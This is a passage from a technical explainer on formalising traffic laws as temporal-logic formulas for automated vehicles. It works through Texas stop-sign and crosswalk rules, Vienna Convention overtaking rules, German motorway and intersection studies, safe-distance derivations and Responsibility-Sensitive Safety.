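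The database leaves each rule's instruction in legal English. FHWA linked rules for the same situation across jurisdictions but chose not to parse the differences between them. A car in Manhattan can therefore use the database to find that a rule on right turns at red lights applies, but someone still has to interpret the rule. In terms of logic, the situation label supplies part of the left-hand side of an implication, but the instruction that belongs on the right-hand side is still prose.

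For a demonstration in the driving simulator CARLA, FHWA used a program to convert each rule into a list of four labels, one each for the action, direction, road situation and intersection signal. A right turn on red would be roughly (turn, right, intersection, red). A second program described the car's intended manoeuvre in the same way. If the manoeuvre matched a rule for the current location, it counted as legal. Otherwise the planner penalised it heavily and looked for another trajectory.

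FHWA tried this on two rules. Where the database did not allow right turns on red, the simulated car planned a path that ended at the stop line, and turned once the light was green. Where it allowed them, the car stopped briefly and then turned on red. On a freeway, the car moved into the left lane to overtake a slow vehicle, then stayed there if the lane was open to general traffic and moved back if it was for passing only.

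The demonstration showed that the same driving software can change its behaviour with the local rule. It says little about whether a program can convert legal text into vectors correctly, since it covered only two rules. It also left out an important part of one of them. State laws that allow a right turn on red generally require the driver to stop first. In the simulation, that stop came from CARLA's default driving logic and had nothing to do with the database. The four-part vector has no place for it, because it describes a single manoeuvre and cannot put events in order. Temporal logic can:

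G((arrive ∧ red) → (¬cross W (stopped ∨ ¬red)))

This requires a car that arrives at a red light not to cross until it has stopped or the light has changed.

### California's code as if-then entries

Huffman's (2023) master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), *Adapting the California Vehicle Code into a Machine-Readable Database*, contributed to the FHWA research and examined the text of the law more closely. Huffman reviewed 290 provisions, mostly by hand. The majority covered definitions, fines and the powers of local authorities rather than the operation of a vehicle. A small share of the rest were too complex for the method to convert. Huffman split the others into conditions and a result, then broke the conditions down into characteristics that a car can look up, such as road type, its own speed and its planned manoeuvre. The finished database uses 60 of these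 characteristics.

For example, section 22348(b) makes it an infraction to drive on a highway at more than 100 miles per hour. The entry has the conditions "road type: highway" and "ego speed: >100", and the result is FALSE, meaning illegal. It translates almost directly into G(highway → v ≤ 100), though comparing speed with a number requires signal temporal logic.

The same entry also shows a problem with translating a code section by section. California's general speed limit is 65 miles per hour, or 70 on some roads, so anyone driving at 101 has already broken another section. Section 22348(b) sets a heavier penalty. A car travelling at 90 satisfies that section's formula but is still speeding, so the car has to check every entry that might apply.

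Huffman's entries can relate the current manoeuvre to the planned one but cannot describe a longer sequence. Many also keep the statute's vague wording. Huffman rated 66% of the provisions at least slightly vague and 24% highly vague, with those on overtaking among the vaguest.

In a simulation, a car using the database came up behind a cyclist, changed lanes to pass, then returned to its lane. The test was easy because Huffman had removed the other vehicles and picked a situation with few vague rules. The planner also scored plans on safety, comfort and progress as well as legality, so it could still choose an illegal plan, for instance if the car had to swerve across a solid line to avoid an object. A formula has no such weighting, so a monitor would report the swerve as a violation.

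### Warwick's structured English

Researchers at the University of Warwick kept the rules in English but restricted the grammar. Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, write each rule as a cause and an effect:

IF (cause) you MUST or MUST NOT (effect), UNLESS (exception)

The causes and effects use standard vocabularies for road conditions and driving behaviour. Writers can join them with AND and OR, and can mark each effect of a manoeuvre as due before, during or after it. This format is the closest of these to temporal logic. IF and MUST form an implication, UNLESS adds a negated condition, and "before" and "after" correspond to temporal operators. Irvine and colleagues were developing a second version in symbolic logic, with automatic translation from the first.

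A rule that follows the grammar is not necessarily checkable. "Distance to junction is sufficient" and "distance to junction is greater than 10m" are both valid, but only the second can be verified without further data. Effects that begin with "be aware that" can never be verified, because no test can establish what a driver or a system is aware of.

Nor does the grammar guarantee a faithful translation. Rule 236 of the UK Highway Code forbids the use of fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced, which is G(foglights → reduced). The Warwick version has two main parts:

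- G((fog ∧ ¬reduced) → ¬foglights)
- G((fog ∧ reduced) → foglights)

The first part applies only when there is fog, so a driver who uses fog lights on a clear night breaks the original rule but not this one. The second part makes fog lights compulsory in thick fog, whereas Rule 236 only permits them.

A similar change occurs in Rule 162, which advises that drivers "should make sure" the road is clear before they overtake. In the Highway Code, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice. The Warwick language has only MUST and MUST NOT, so the advice became a duty. Differences like these are hard to see in a paragraph of English but fairly easy to see in a formula, which is a reason to continue to the symbolic version.

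### Who would write an official version?

If every company translates the law for itself, each may arrive at different rules for the same street. The 2024 playbook by Garrett and colleagues, written for the US Department of Transportation, sets out how governments and industry could agree on a shared specification. It considers three ways to organise the work:

| Approach | Who writes it | Who maintains it | Precedent | Main risk |
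|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder process | A self-selected, open group | A similar group, perhaps a nonprofit | The data format for public transport timetables | No central authority, so decisions may stall |
| Agency and industry partnership | A working group of public agencies and associations | A standards organisation | The federal data format for work zones | Bureaucracy and unequal influence |
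| Formal standards process | An expert committee at one standards organisation | The same organisation | SAE's standards on cooperative driving | Slow work and a narrow membership |

Garrett and colleagues chose the partnership, which the US Department of Transportation would convene with associations of state legislators, highway officials, prosecutors, carmakers and motorists. Once the working group accepted the specification, a body such as SAE International or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would turn it into a standard and revise it as needed. ISO is already developing a standard for distributing electronic traffic rules securely, but it covers only the "envelope" and leaves the content of the rules to others.

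The playbook leaves open whether the specification would contain the text of statutes or standard interpretations that a machine can apply. Garrett and colleagues estimate that translating rules is "an order of magnitude" more complex than cataloguing them. Developers increasingly want the translation, because it would save them work and might reduce their liability if an interpretation turned out to be wrong. Legislators and state agencies have less reason to help, since their laws are valid as they stand. But without their help, nobody with authority over the law would have confirmed that the machine version means the same as the original.

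Industry has meanwhile begun to work on interpreting traffic law. SAE International's *Framing Rules of the Road Compliance for Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a white paper from June, proposes a common engineering method for turning that law into unambiguous, testable requirements. SAE International argues that human drivers manage with handbooks, experience and social norms, but an automated system needs the relevant law as "explicit objective logic". The white paper doesn't supply formulas, but its method produces requirements that are close to them. Once an engineer has replaced "reasonable and prudent" with a measurable distance, they only have to define the propositions and choose the operators. Courts are not bound by that distance, so they could still find that a car that always kept to it had followed too closely.

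## How is a written traffic rule turned into a formula?

Most of the decisions in translating a traffic rule by hand concern the law and the road, and only a few concern logic. The procedure has six steps:

1. Pick one provision, and note its jurisdiction and the date of the text.
2. Separate the trigger from the duty.
3. Decide what the legal terms mean, using the code's own definitions where it has them.
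4. Define the atomic propositions and ground them, which means specifying how a computer works out from maps, sensors or simulator data whether each one is true.
5. Choose the logical and temporal operators.
6. Test the formula on traces of lawful and unlawful driving, and revise it if it gives a wrong verdict.

The Texas provision on stopping at a stop sign is a good example because it is short and the obvious formula for it is wrong.

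### Reading the provision

Subsection (a) of Section 544.010 of the Texas Transportation Code requires a driver "approaching an intersection with a stop sign" to stop, according to the current text reprinted in Justia's *Section 544.010. Stop Signs and Yield Signs* (2024). Approaching is the trigger and stopping is the duty. The rule exempts drivers whom a police officer or a traffic signal directs to proceed.

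Under subsection (c), the driver must stop at a clearly marked stop line. If there is no line, the driver must stop before the crosswalk, and if there is no crosswalk either, at the place nearest the intersecting road that gives a view of approaching traffic. This order dates from September 2023, when the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3558* (2023) took effect. Until then, the crosswalk came first and the line second. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) explains that Texas statutes had differed on where to stop. At a junction with both markings, the old text allowed a driver to stop between the line and the crosswalk, which now violates the rule.

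An engineer has to read the section alongside related ones. Section 544.007, in the Texas Legislature's *Traffic Signs, Signals, and Markings*, requires drivers to treat most unlit traffic signals as stop signs. A trigger based only on stop signs would therefore miss a junction where the signals have lost power.

Other sections add rules for what happens after the stop. Justia's *Section 545.153. Vehicle Entering Stop or Yield Intersection* (2024) requires the driver to yield to vehicles that are already in the intersection or approaching closely. Justia's *Section 545.151. Vehicle Approaching or Entering Intersection* (2023) permits the driver to proceed once they can enter safely. These provisions need their own formulas, because a car that stops at the line and then pulls out in front of a lorry has still obeyed section 544.010.

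The engineer also has to decide what "shall stop" means for a driver who turns into a petrol station just before the line. Under a literal reading, this driver breaks the rule by approaching the sign and not stopping at it. The formulas below use a more sensible reading, that nobody may enter the intersection without stopping first.

### Grounding the propositions

The stop-sign rule needs three atomic propositions.

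| Proposition | True when | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| at_sign | The front of the ego vehicle is between a point 10 metres before the required stopping place and the edge of the intersection | Map, vehicle position |
| stopped | The vehicle is stationary with its front at the required stopping place | Map, vehicle position, wheel speed |
| enter | Any part of the vehicle is inside the intersection | Map, vehicle position |

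Texas law supplies some of these definitions. Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 541.401* defines a required stop as "to completely cease movement", so slowing to walking pace does not count. Public.Law's *Tex. Transp. Code Section 541.303* defines an ordinary right-angled intersection as the area inside its kerb lines, or inside the edges of the roadways if there are no kerbs.

The 10 metres are the engineer's choice, since the code gives no distance for "approaching". The zone has to be long enough that at least one reading falls inside it. If the log contains one reading per second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can cross the zone between readings. Then *at_sign* is never true, and any formula with that trigger is satisfied. With ten readings per second, the car moves only 2 metres between readings.

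The value of *at_sign* can come from a map or from the car's camera. If the camera misses the sign, the formula misses the violation, as with the work-zone formula. A map avoids this but may list a sign that has fallen over. Section 544.004 bars enforcement where a required sign is out of position or not legible enough for "an ordinarily observant person", so a monitor that relies on the map would flag some drivers who could not be convicted in Texas. One solution is to take *at_sign* from the map and have a person check the recorded images whenever the monitor reports a violation.

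The same formula can serve another state with only a change to the definition of the stopping place. According to Justia's *Section 22450* (2024), California drivers must also stop at the line or, if there is none, before the crosswalk. Where there is neither, they must stop at the entrance to the intersecting roadway, whether or not they have a view from there.

### Choosing the operators

"Do not enter until you have stopped" suggests this formula:

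G(at_sign → (¬enter W stopped))

Weak until (W) is the right operator here because it accepts a car that turns off before the junction or is still waiting when the log ends. The formula also catches a car that rolls through without stopping. But it also flags the most common kind of lawful driving, as in the next trace, where the car reaches the sign at step 1, stops at step 2, rolls forward at step 3 and enters the junction at step 4.

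| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at_sign | false | true | true | true | false |
| stopped | false | false | true | false | false |
| enter | false | false | false | false | true |
| ¬enter W stopped | true | true | true | false | false |
| at_sign → (¬enter W stopped) | true | true | true | **false** | true |

At step 3 the car is still between the stop line and the intersection, so *at_sign* is true. The formula applies anew at every step, looking only at that step and later ones, so the stop at step 2 does not count. The car must therefore stop again before it enters the intersection, but it has already left the only place where a stop would count.

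The duty should begin once, when the car arrives. An arrival is a step at which *at_sign* is false, followed by one at which it is true:

G((¬at_sign ∧ X at_sign) → X(¬enter W stopped))

The second X delays checking the duty until the first step inside the zone, so the same lawful trace now satisfies the formula.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬at_sign ∧ X at_sign | true | false | false | false | false |
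| X(¬enter W stopped) | true | true | false | false | false |
| Whole implication | true | true | true | true | true |

The trigger is true only at step 0, and the car meets the duty at that step. No new trigger has occurred by step 3, so the car may roll forward.

A repair like this can easily make a formula too weak, so the repaired formula also needs a test on unlawful driving. In this example, the car reaches the stop sign at step 1 and enters the intersection at step 3 without stopping.

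| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at_sign | false | true | true | false | false |
| stopped | false | false | false | false | false |
| enter | false | false | false | true | true |
| First formula's implication | true | **false** | **false** | true | true |
| Repaired formula's implication | **false** | true | true | true | true |

The drive violates both formulas. With the repaired one, the violation appears at step 0, the step before the arrival, because that is when its trigger is true. An investigator who doesn't know this will look at the wrong moment of the recording.

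*Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving* (Gangopadhyay, Soora and Dasgupta, 2021) uses the same kind of trigger for red lights. Its formula begins with □(¬red ∧ ○red → ○(…)), where the omitted part keeps the vehicle stationary until the light is no longer red. Taken literally, this requires a car to be stationary at the first time step when the light is red, however fast it was going one step earlier. In the accompanying text, the car starts braking at that step, which is physically possible. The paper contains five such formulas, covering red lights, the distances to vehicles ahead and alongside, priority at junctions, and lane changes. Gangopadhyay and colleagues took them from well-known driving rules rather than a particular traffic code, and grounded them in data from the CARLA simulator.

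### More tests for the stop-sign formula

An arrival trigger works only if the log includes the arrival. If a recording begins with the car already inside the zone, *at_sign* never changes from false to true, so the car can roll through the junction and still satisfy the formula. Adding the first formula without its G, as a check on step 0 alone, would catch this car, but it would also flag a driver whose recording began just after a lawful stop. Starting each recording before the car reaches the zone is safer.

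Unsteady data cause the opposite error. Suppose *at_sign* comes from a camera, and a passing van hides the sign for a moment after the car has stopped. When *at_sign* turns false and then true again, the formula counts a second arrival and flags the driver for not stopping again. Determining *at_sign* from the car's position on the map prevents this as long as the position signal is steady.

The exception for drivers whom an officer or a signal directs to proceed can be added to the release condition, which gives ¬enter W (stopped ∨ directed). This is easy to write, but it is hard to tell whether *directed* is true, because the car has to recognise an officer's gestures.

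The duty to yield after stopping shows why the last step of a log needs its own test. Let *conflict* be true when another vehicle has the right of way under section 545.153. A first version might be G((at_sign ∧ conflict) → X ¬enter), meaning that a car at the sign does not enter at the next step while there is a conflict. If the log ends while the car is waiting, there is no next step. With the strong next operator that De Giacomo and Vardi use, X ¬enter is then false, and the formula flags a patient driver. Moving the negation solves the problem:

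G((at_sign ∧ conflict) → ¬X enter)

At the last step, X enter is false, so ¬X enter is true. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) defines a weak next operator that has the same effect. The repaired stop formula has the same truth value with either operator, as long as its two Xs are both strong or both weak.

### A pedestrian formula that permits a collision

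Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used 15 LTL formulas to grade driving plans that a language model had written. The first is

G(pedestrian → F stop)

which requires that whenever there is a pedestrian, the car eventually stops. It sets no limit on how late the stop may come. A car can hit the pedestrian and stop afterwards, or drive on and stop at a red light a mile away. Their stop-sign formula, G(stop_sign → F stop), has the same defect, since a car can run the sign and stop somewhere else.

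Some of the other formulas make up for this defect. One forbids going straight with a pedestrian in front, and another forbids turning right with a pedestrian on the right. But for left turns, the defective formula is the only one of the 15 that mentions pedestrians. The fine-tuned model's plan for a left turn at a traffic light passed all 15, although it has the car turn when the left-turn light is green, without checking for pedestrians.

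Section 544.007 of the Texas code is a better starting point. It requires a driver with a green signal to "stop and yield" to pedestrians who are lawfully in an adjacent crosswalk. Let *ped* be true when such a pedestrian is in the crosswalk that the car is about to cross, and *oncw* when any part of the car is on that crosswalk. The duty to yield becomes

G((ped ∧ ¬oncw) → ¬X oncw)

If a pedestrian is in the crosswalk and the car is not, the car must not be in it at the next step. This is a safety property, so a monitor can report a violation as soon as it occurs. In the trace below, the pedestrian enters the crosswalk at step 1, the car hits them at step 2, and the car stops at step 3.

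| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ped | false | true | true | true |
| oncw | false | false | true | true |
| stop | false | false | false | true |
| ped → F stop | true | true | true | true |
| (ped ∧ ¬oncw) → ¬X oncw | true | **false** | true | true |

The drive satisfies the published formula but violates the new one. A car that stops before the crosswalk, waits for the pedestrian to leave, and then drives on satisfies both.

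The condition ¬oncw exempts a driver who is already on the crosswalk when someone steps onto it. The simpler formula G(ped → ¬oncw) would treat that driver as breaking the rule, even though it may be best to keep moving and clear the crosswalk.

The yield formula leaves out half of "stop and yield". A driver who slows down and lets the pedestrian finish crossing, without ever coming to a halt, satisfies it. If the engineer decides that the law requires a halt even then, the stop-sign pattern works here too. Let *due* be true while the car is approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian in it, and let *stopped* now mean stationary before the crosswalk:

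G((¬due ∧ X due) → X(¬oncw W stopped))

Grounding *ped* raises legal questions. The word "lawfully" excludes some people, perhaps including someone who jumps out too late for any car to stop. If *ped* includes that person, the car would violate the formula in a situation it could not avoid. The law's wording can also change. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2039* uses "pedestrians or sidewalk users" in place of "pedestrians", so a detector trained only on people walking might miss some people the new wording covers. The formula applies only to crosswalks, so protecting people elsewhere on the road requires a separate ban on collisions.

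### Overtaking rules from the Vienna Convention

Overtaking is harder to formalise than stopping because it is a sequence of positions relative to another vehicle. One option is to make *overtaking* an atomic proposition and have a separate program recognise the manoeuvre. *From Specifications to Behavior* (Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll, 2019) reports that an earlier LTL version of German traffic rules did this. This keeps the formulas short, but much of the interpretation of the rule is then in the program, where a lawyer is unlikely to find it.

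Esterle and colleagues wrote the sequence into the formula. They divided the free space around each road user into four regions and used four propositions to record whether the ego vehicle is in front of, behind, left of, or right of that road user. Two more propositions record whether the ego vehicle is on a crosswalk or on ordinary carriageway. They called this a semantic state space because it describes a scene by these relations instead of by coordinates. A program determines which propositions are true from a list of detected objects and their predicted movements.

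They used these propositions to formalise three rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. In the table's last formula, *front* means in front of a pedestrian. Elsewhere, positions are relative to another vehicle.

| Rule | Formula | Change from the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Do not overtake on the right, except in congested traffic (Articles 11.1 and 11.6) | ¬congested → G ¬(behind ∧ X(behind U (right U front))) | A separate module decides what counts as congestion |
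| Do not overtake a vehicle that is slowing down or waiting at a crosswalk (Article 11.9) | G ¬(behind ∧ X(behind U (left U (front ∧ crosswalk)))) | The ban applies even if the other vehicle is not slowing down |
| Stop for pedestrians who are using or about to use a crosswalk (Article 21.3) | G ¬(crosswalk ∧ front) | The car must keep off the crosswalk in front of the pedestrian, but need not stop |

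The first formula forbids a car from being behind another car, then to its right, then in front of it, however long it spends in each position. Esterle and colleagues tested the formula on eight short traces. It rejected the sequence behind, right, right, front, but accepted right, right, front, front, because a car that starts alongside another has not overtaken it from behind.

The proposition *congested* is outside the G, so it is evaluated only at step 0. If a trace begins in a traffic jam, the ban never applies to that trace, even after the road clears. This matters little in the four-second plans that Esterle and colleagues checked, but it would matter in an hour-long log. Moving ¬congested inside the brackets, next to *behind*, would apply the congestion test each time an overtaking manoeuvre begins.

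The first two formulas also allow a car in congested traffic to pass on the right of a vehicle waiting at a crosswalk. The ban on overtaking on the right does not apply in such traffic, and the crosswalk rule covers only overtaking on the left. Only the pedestrian formula could prohibit this, and only if the car has detected the pedestrian, whom the waiting vehicle may be hiding.

A planner can also split a forbidden manoeuvre into two permitted ones. Its first plan moves the car into the right-hand lane, and its next plan passes the other vehicle and moves back. Neither plan contains the whole sequence, so checking each one separately misses the violation. The stop-sign formula has the same problem when a log begins too late. Esterle and colleagues suggest including past positions in each trace.

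In a simulation of a two-lane road with a crosswalk, the three formulas rejected 56 of 139 candidate manoeuvres. Some of the 139 may have been physically impossible, since the program listed them without checking whether a car could perform them. The formulas do not cover speed or any rule that involves more than one other road user. They also leave out distance, so "to the right of" could describe a vehicle level with the car or one 30 metres ahead.

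Tulcan and colleagues add a rough measure of distance for motorway driving by dividing the road into a grid of cells. A formula can then express that another vehicle is in one of the three cells ahead. The grid is a simplified scene graph, a data structure that lists objects and the relations between them. Their logic also names vehicles, so a formula can refer to the same vehicle at different times.

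### Three articles of Chinese traffic law

In *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), Liu, Zhou and colleagues followed a procedure much like the six steps above. They split a law into a trigger p and a requirement q, wrote it as G(p → q), and then used experts or statistics to choose numbers for vague terms such as "safe distance". They gave one example each for road infrastructure, temporary traffic control and driving behaviour.

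Their formulas need some care, because their list of operators has ∨ for "and" and ∧ for "or", the reverse of standard notation. In standard notation the three examples are:

| Provision | Formula |
|---|---|
| Red light (Article 40 of the implementing regulation) | G((signal_on_lane ∧ red) → ¬past_line) |
| Reserved lanes (Article 37 of the Road Traffic Safety Law) | G ¬(reserved_lane ∧ ¬permitted_vehicle) |
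| Returning to the lane after overtaking (Article 47 of the implementing regulation) | G(cross_right → (signalled_3s ∧ gap_safe)) |

Copying the printed symbols into a standard tool would produce very different rules. The reserved-lane formula would become G ¬(reserved_lane ∨ ¬permitted_vehicle), which an ordinary car violates wherever it is. The red-light formula would forbid passing the stop line in any lane that has a signal, even on green. Testing either formula on a single lawful trace would reveal the mistake.

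The overtaking formula differs from the law in other ways. The article requires the driver to signal and return to the original lane once there is a safe gap. The formula governs how the car returns but does not require it to return, so a car that overtakes and stays in the left lane satisfies it. The formula also applies more widely than the article, since *cross_right* is true for any move to the right, even if the car has not just overtaken. *signalled_3s* depends on the past, so the program that grounds it has to keep a timer.

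Liu and colleagues tested the reserved-lane rule and part of the overtaking rule in CARLA. They modelled the reserved lane on those Beijing set aside for the 2022 Winter Olympics. Each test involved one law and one other vehicle, and the overtaking test checked the gap but not the turn signal.

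## What if a rule depends on distance, speed or seconds?

Plain LTL has no clock and no numbers, so a formula can only refer to time and distance through true-or-false propositions computed elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' overtaking formula, for example, contains *signalled_3s*, which depends on a timer, and *gap_safe*, which depends on a distance. Similarly, "keep a safe distance" becomes G(follows → safe), which leaves the definition of a safe distance, the part a court might argue about, to the program that computes *safe*.

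Many researchers handle such rules by putting the numerical limit inside a proposition. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) expresses German rules for dual carriageways in LTL. Mehdipour and colleagues explain that one of its propositions, acc(i), means that vehicle i accelerates at more than some limit. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), whose planner checks a language model's driving decisions against formulas, also defines propositions as functions of the vehicle's state. The method works, but the true-or-false result does not show how close the car came to the limit.

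LTL can express a time limit as a number of steps if the time between steps is fixed. With ten readings per second, "within three seconds" means now or at one of the next 30 steps, which an engineer can write with 30 nested X operators. If the sampling rate changes, the formula no longer represents three seconds.

### Adding a clock and numbers

In metric temporal logic (MTL), F[0,10] φ is true if φ holds at some moment in the next 10 seconds, and G[0,10] φ is true if φ holds throughout them. This repairs the earlier fallback formula, G(¬odd → F mrc), which had no deadline:

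G(¬odd → F[0,10] mrc)

The car now has 10 seconds (an illustrative figure) to reach a minimal risk condition. A monitor can report a violation if the car hasn't done so by then, so the deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property.

In signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical thresholds, the formula

G((gap < 30) → F[0,3](gap ≥ 30))

requires a car that comes within 30 metres of the vehicle ahead to restore the gap within three seconds. But 30 metres is generous in a traffic jam and may be too little on a motorway, so a useful threshold has to depend on speed.

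### Deriving a safe distance

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulation (StVO) requires drivers to stay far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. It doesn't specify a distance in metres, but one can be calculated using simple mechanics.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed in that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). Before braking, the driver or the software needs a reaction time t, during which the car covers a further v·t. The vehicle ahead covers v_lead²/(2a_lead) before it stops. The follower avoids a collision if the gap makes up the difference:

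d_safe = v²/(2a) − v_lead²/(2a_lead) + v·t

Suppose the follower is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the lead car at 25 m/s, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.5 seconds. The follower travels 15 metres before it starts braking and another 900/16 = 56.25 metres before it stops. The lead car stops after 625/16 = 39.06 metres. The required gap is 15 + 56.25 − 39.06, or about 32.2 metres.

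This calculation compares only the two cars' stopping positions, which is enough if the lead car brakes at least as hard as the follower. The gap is then smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped, so they cannot collide in between. If the result is negative, any positive gap is enough.

The comparison can fail if the follower has the better brakes. If the follower brakes at 10 m/s² and the lead car at 4 m/s², with the same speeds and reaction time, the formula gives −18 metres, which suggests that no gap is needed. But the follower is faster at first and gains about 7 metres before their speeds are equal. If it started 5 metres behind, it would hit the lead car, even though its stopping distance is shorter.

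The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic also leaves the safe distance undefined. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, by Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, gives a definition with a formal proof, and programs that check whether a vehicle complies. Such a proof rules out mistakes like the one above, but it cannot show that a particular car will brake at 8 m/s² on a wet road.

### By how much did the car break the rule?

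Because STL compares numbers, it can also measure how far a drive was from the limit, which is called robustness. For a comparison written as g ≥ 0, the robustness at any moment is the value of g. Negation reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value over time, and F takes the largest. The drive satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

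Suppose the required gap stays at 32.2 metres while the actual gap changes:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 41 | 35 | 30 | 33 |
| Gap − 32.2 (m) | 8.8 | 2.8 | **−2.2** | 0.8 |

The robustness of G(gap − 32.2 ≥ 0) is −2.2 metres, the lowest value in the bottom row. In a real drive, the required gap changes too. Once the follower has slowed to 25 m/s, the speed of the car ahead, it needs a gap of only 12.5 metres.

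Since G keeps only the worst moment, a car that is 2.2 metres too close for an instant gets the same score as one that stays that close for ten minutes. Scores in different units are also hard to combine. Gressenbuch and Althoff's *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* defines the robustness of "this vehicle is cutting in" as the minimum of several quantities, including distances in metres and an angle in radians. A car one metre from a boundary and turned by 0.05 radians scores 0.05, mainly because small turns are small numbers in radians.

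Robustness is still useful as a warning because it falls before a violation. Gressenbuch and Althoff fed such scores into neural networks to predict when other drivers on German motorways would break a rule. This often worked better than predicting the vehicles' paths and then checking them against the rules.

### German motorway rules in MTL

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) contains nine rules for German motorways. The researchers drew on the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. They first wrote each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it without reading logic, and then defined the propositions and the formula. They split Section 4(1) of the StVO into two rules because it restricts both following distance and when the driver in front may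 brake.

In slightly simplified form, the safe-distance rule is

G((samelane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3](cutin ∧ P ¬cutin)) → safe)

*Ahead* means that the other vehicle is in front, and *safe* compares the gap with d_safe. The operators O ("once") and P ("previously") refer to earlier steps. The expression cutin ∧ P ¬cutin is true at the step when another vehicle starts to cut in, much as ¬at_sign ∧ X at_sign marked the arrival at a stop sign. If a cut-in started in the last three seconds, the rule does not apply, so a driver is not at fault for a gap that another vehicle has just shortened.

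Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Recorded vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.1% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 5.1% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 22.1% |
| Do not impede traffic by driving slowly | 0.2% |
| Do not stop outside congestion | 0% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left, with exceptions | 0.8% |
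| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 0% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 0% |
| Leave the right-hand lane free for a vehicle about to join | Not checked, as the recordings had no access ramps |
| At least one of the rules checked | 63.4% |

The separate percentages add up to 65.3%, only slightly more than the share that broke any rule, which means few vehicles broke more than one. This may be because a driver close behind another vehicle cannot go much faster than it. Each recording lasts only several seconds, so the share of drivers who break at least one rule over a whole journey is probably higher.

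The absence of violations is weaker evidence of good driving than it seems, because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned around or had to form an emergency lane. It does show that these formulas raised no false alarms in ordinary traffic.

The formulas also depend on numerical definitions of legal terms. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll left *congested* to a separate module. Maierhofer and colleagues count a vehicle as in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. Under this definition, the first three cars in a jam are not in congestion. The definition of slow-moving traffic also requires three vehicles ahead, so the emergency-lane rule does not apply to these cars, although they may be blocking an ambulance.

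### German intersection rules

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extends the work to junctions. Its five rules cover stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority signs and left turns. Lawyers from the Robotics Law Research Center in Würzburg advised on the rules. The paper lists the legal provisions behind each rule and, for most of them, court decisions or commentary. The rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police signals, and assume the ego vehicle has a clear view of the junction.

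At a yellow light, the law tells drivers to wait for the next signal, but a car that is already very close to the junction cannot stop in time. Citing several court decisions, the researchers forbid crossing on yellow only if the car could have stopped before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, stopping at that rate takes about 24 metres, ignoring reaction time, so a car closer than this when the light changes may continue.

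For stop signs, the formula is roughly

G((passline ∧ stopsign ∧ ¬light) → O(G[0,3](linefront ∧ still)))

A car that passes the line at a stop sign, where no working traffic light applies, must at some earlier time have stood still for three seconds within a metre of the line. This rule avoids the repeated trigger in the Texas example because it looks back only once, when the car crosses the line. But O has no time limit here, so in a long recording, a proper stop at one junction would also satisfy the rule at every later one. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming one junction per recording.

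About 90% of the vehicles recorded at two German junctions satisfied the stop rule. Most of them never passed a stop sign, so they satisfied the implication automatically, and the violation rate among drivers who did face a sign must have been well above 10%. Many rolled slowly over the line, and some stopped on it or just after it. It is impossible to tell from the recordings alone how many of these drivers a court would have convicted, because the researchers chose the three-second minimum themselves. In Texas, where stopping means only ceasing all movement, a one-second halt would be enough.

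Almost all recorded drivers gave way correctly. About 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late, but these vehicles came from a traffic simulator, so the figure isn't evidence about human drivers.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model of careful driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017. It is meant to make the "duty of care" in liability law precise enough for a machine. Its premise is that a car that follows the rules may be in an accident but never causes one. RSS has no legal force, and Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that it is not based on any national law.

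RSS assumes a worse case than the earlier derivation. During its reaction time ρ, the follower may still be accelerating at a rate a_max. Afterwards it brakes at only a moderate rate b_min, while the lead car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max:

d_RSS = v·ρ + a_max·ρ²/2 + (v + a_max·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_lead²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. A similar formula gives the required sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short.

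Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated the model into STL. Being too close does not in itself violate their main formula. It requires a proper response once the gap becomes too short. With their numbers, and leaving out the conditions on the lead car, the lengthwise part is

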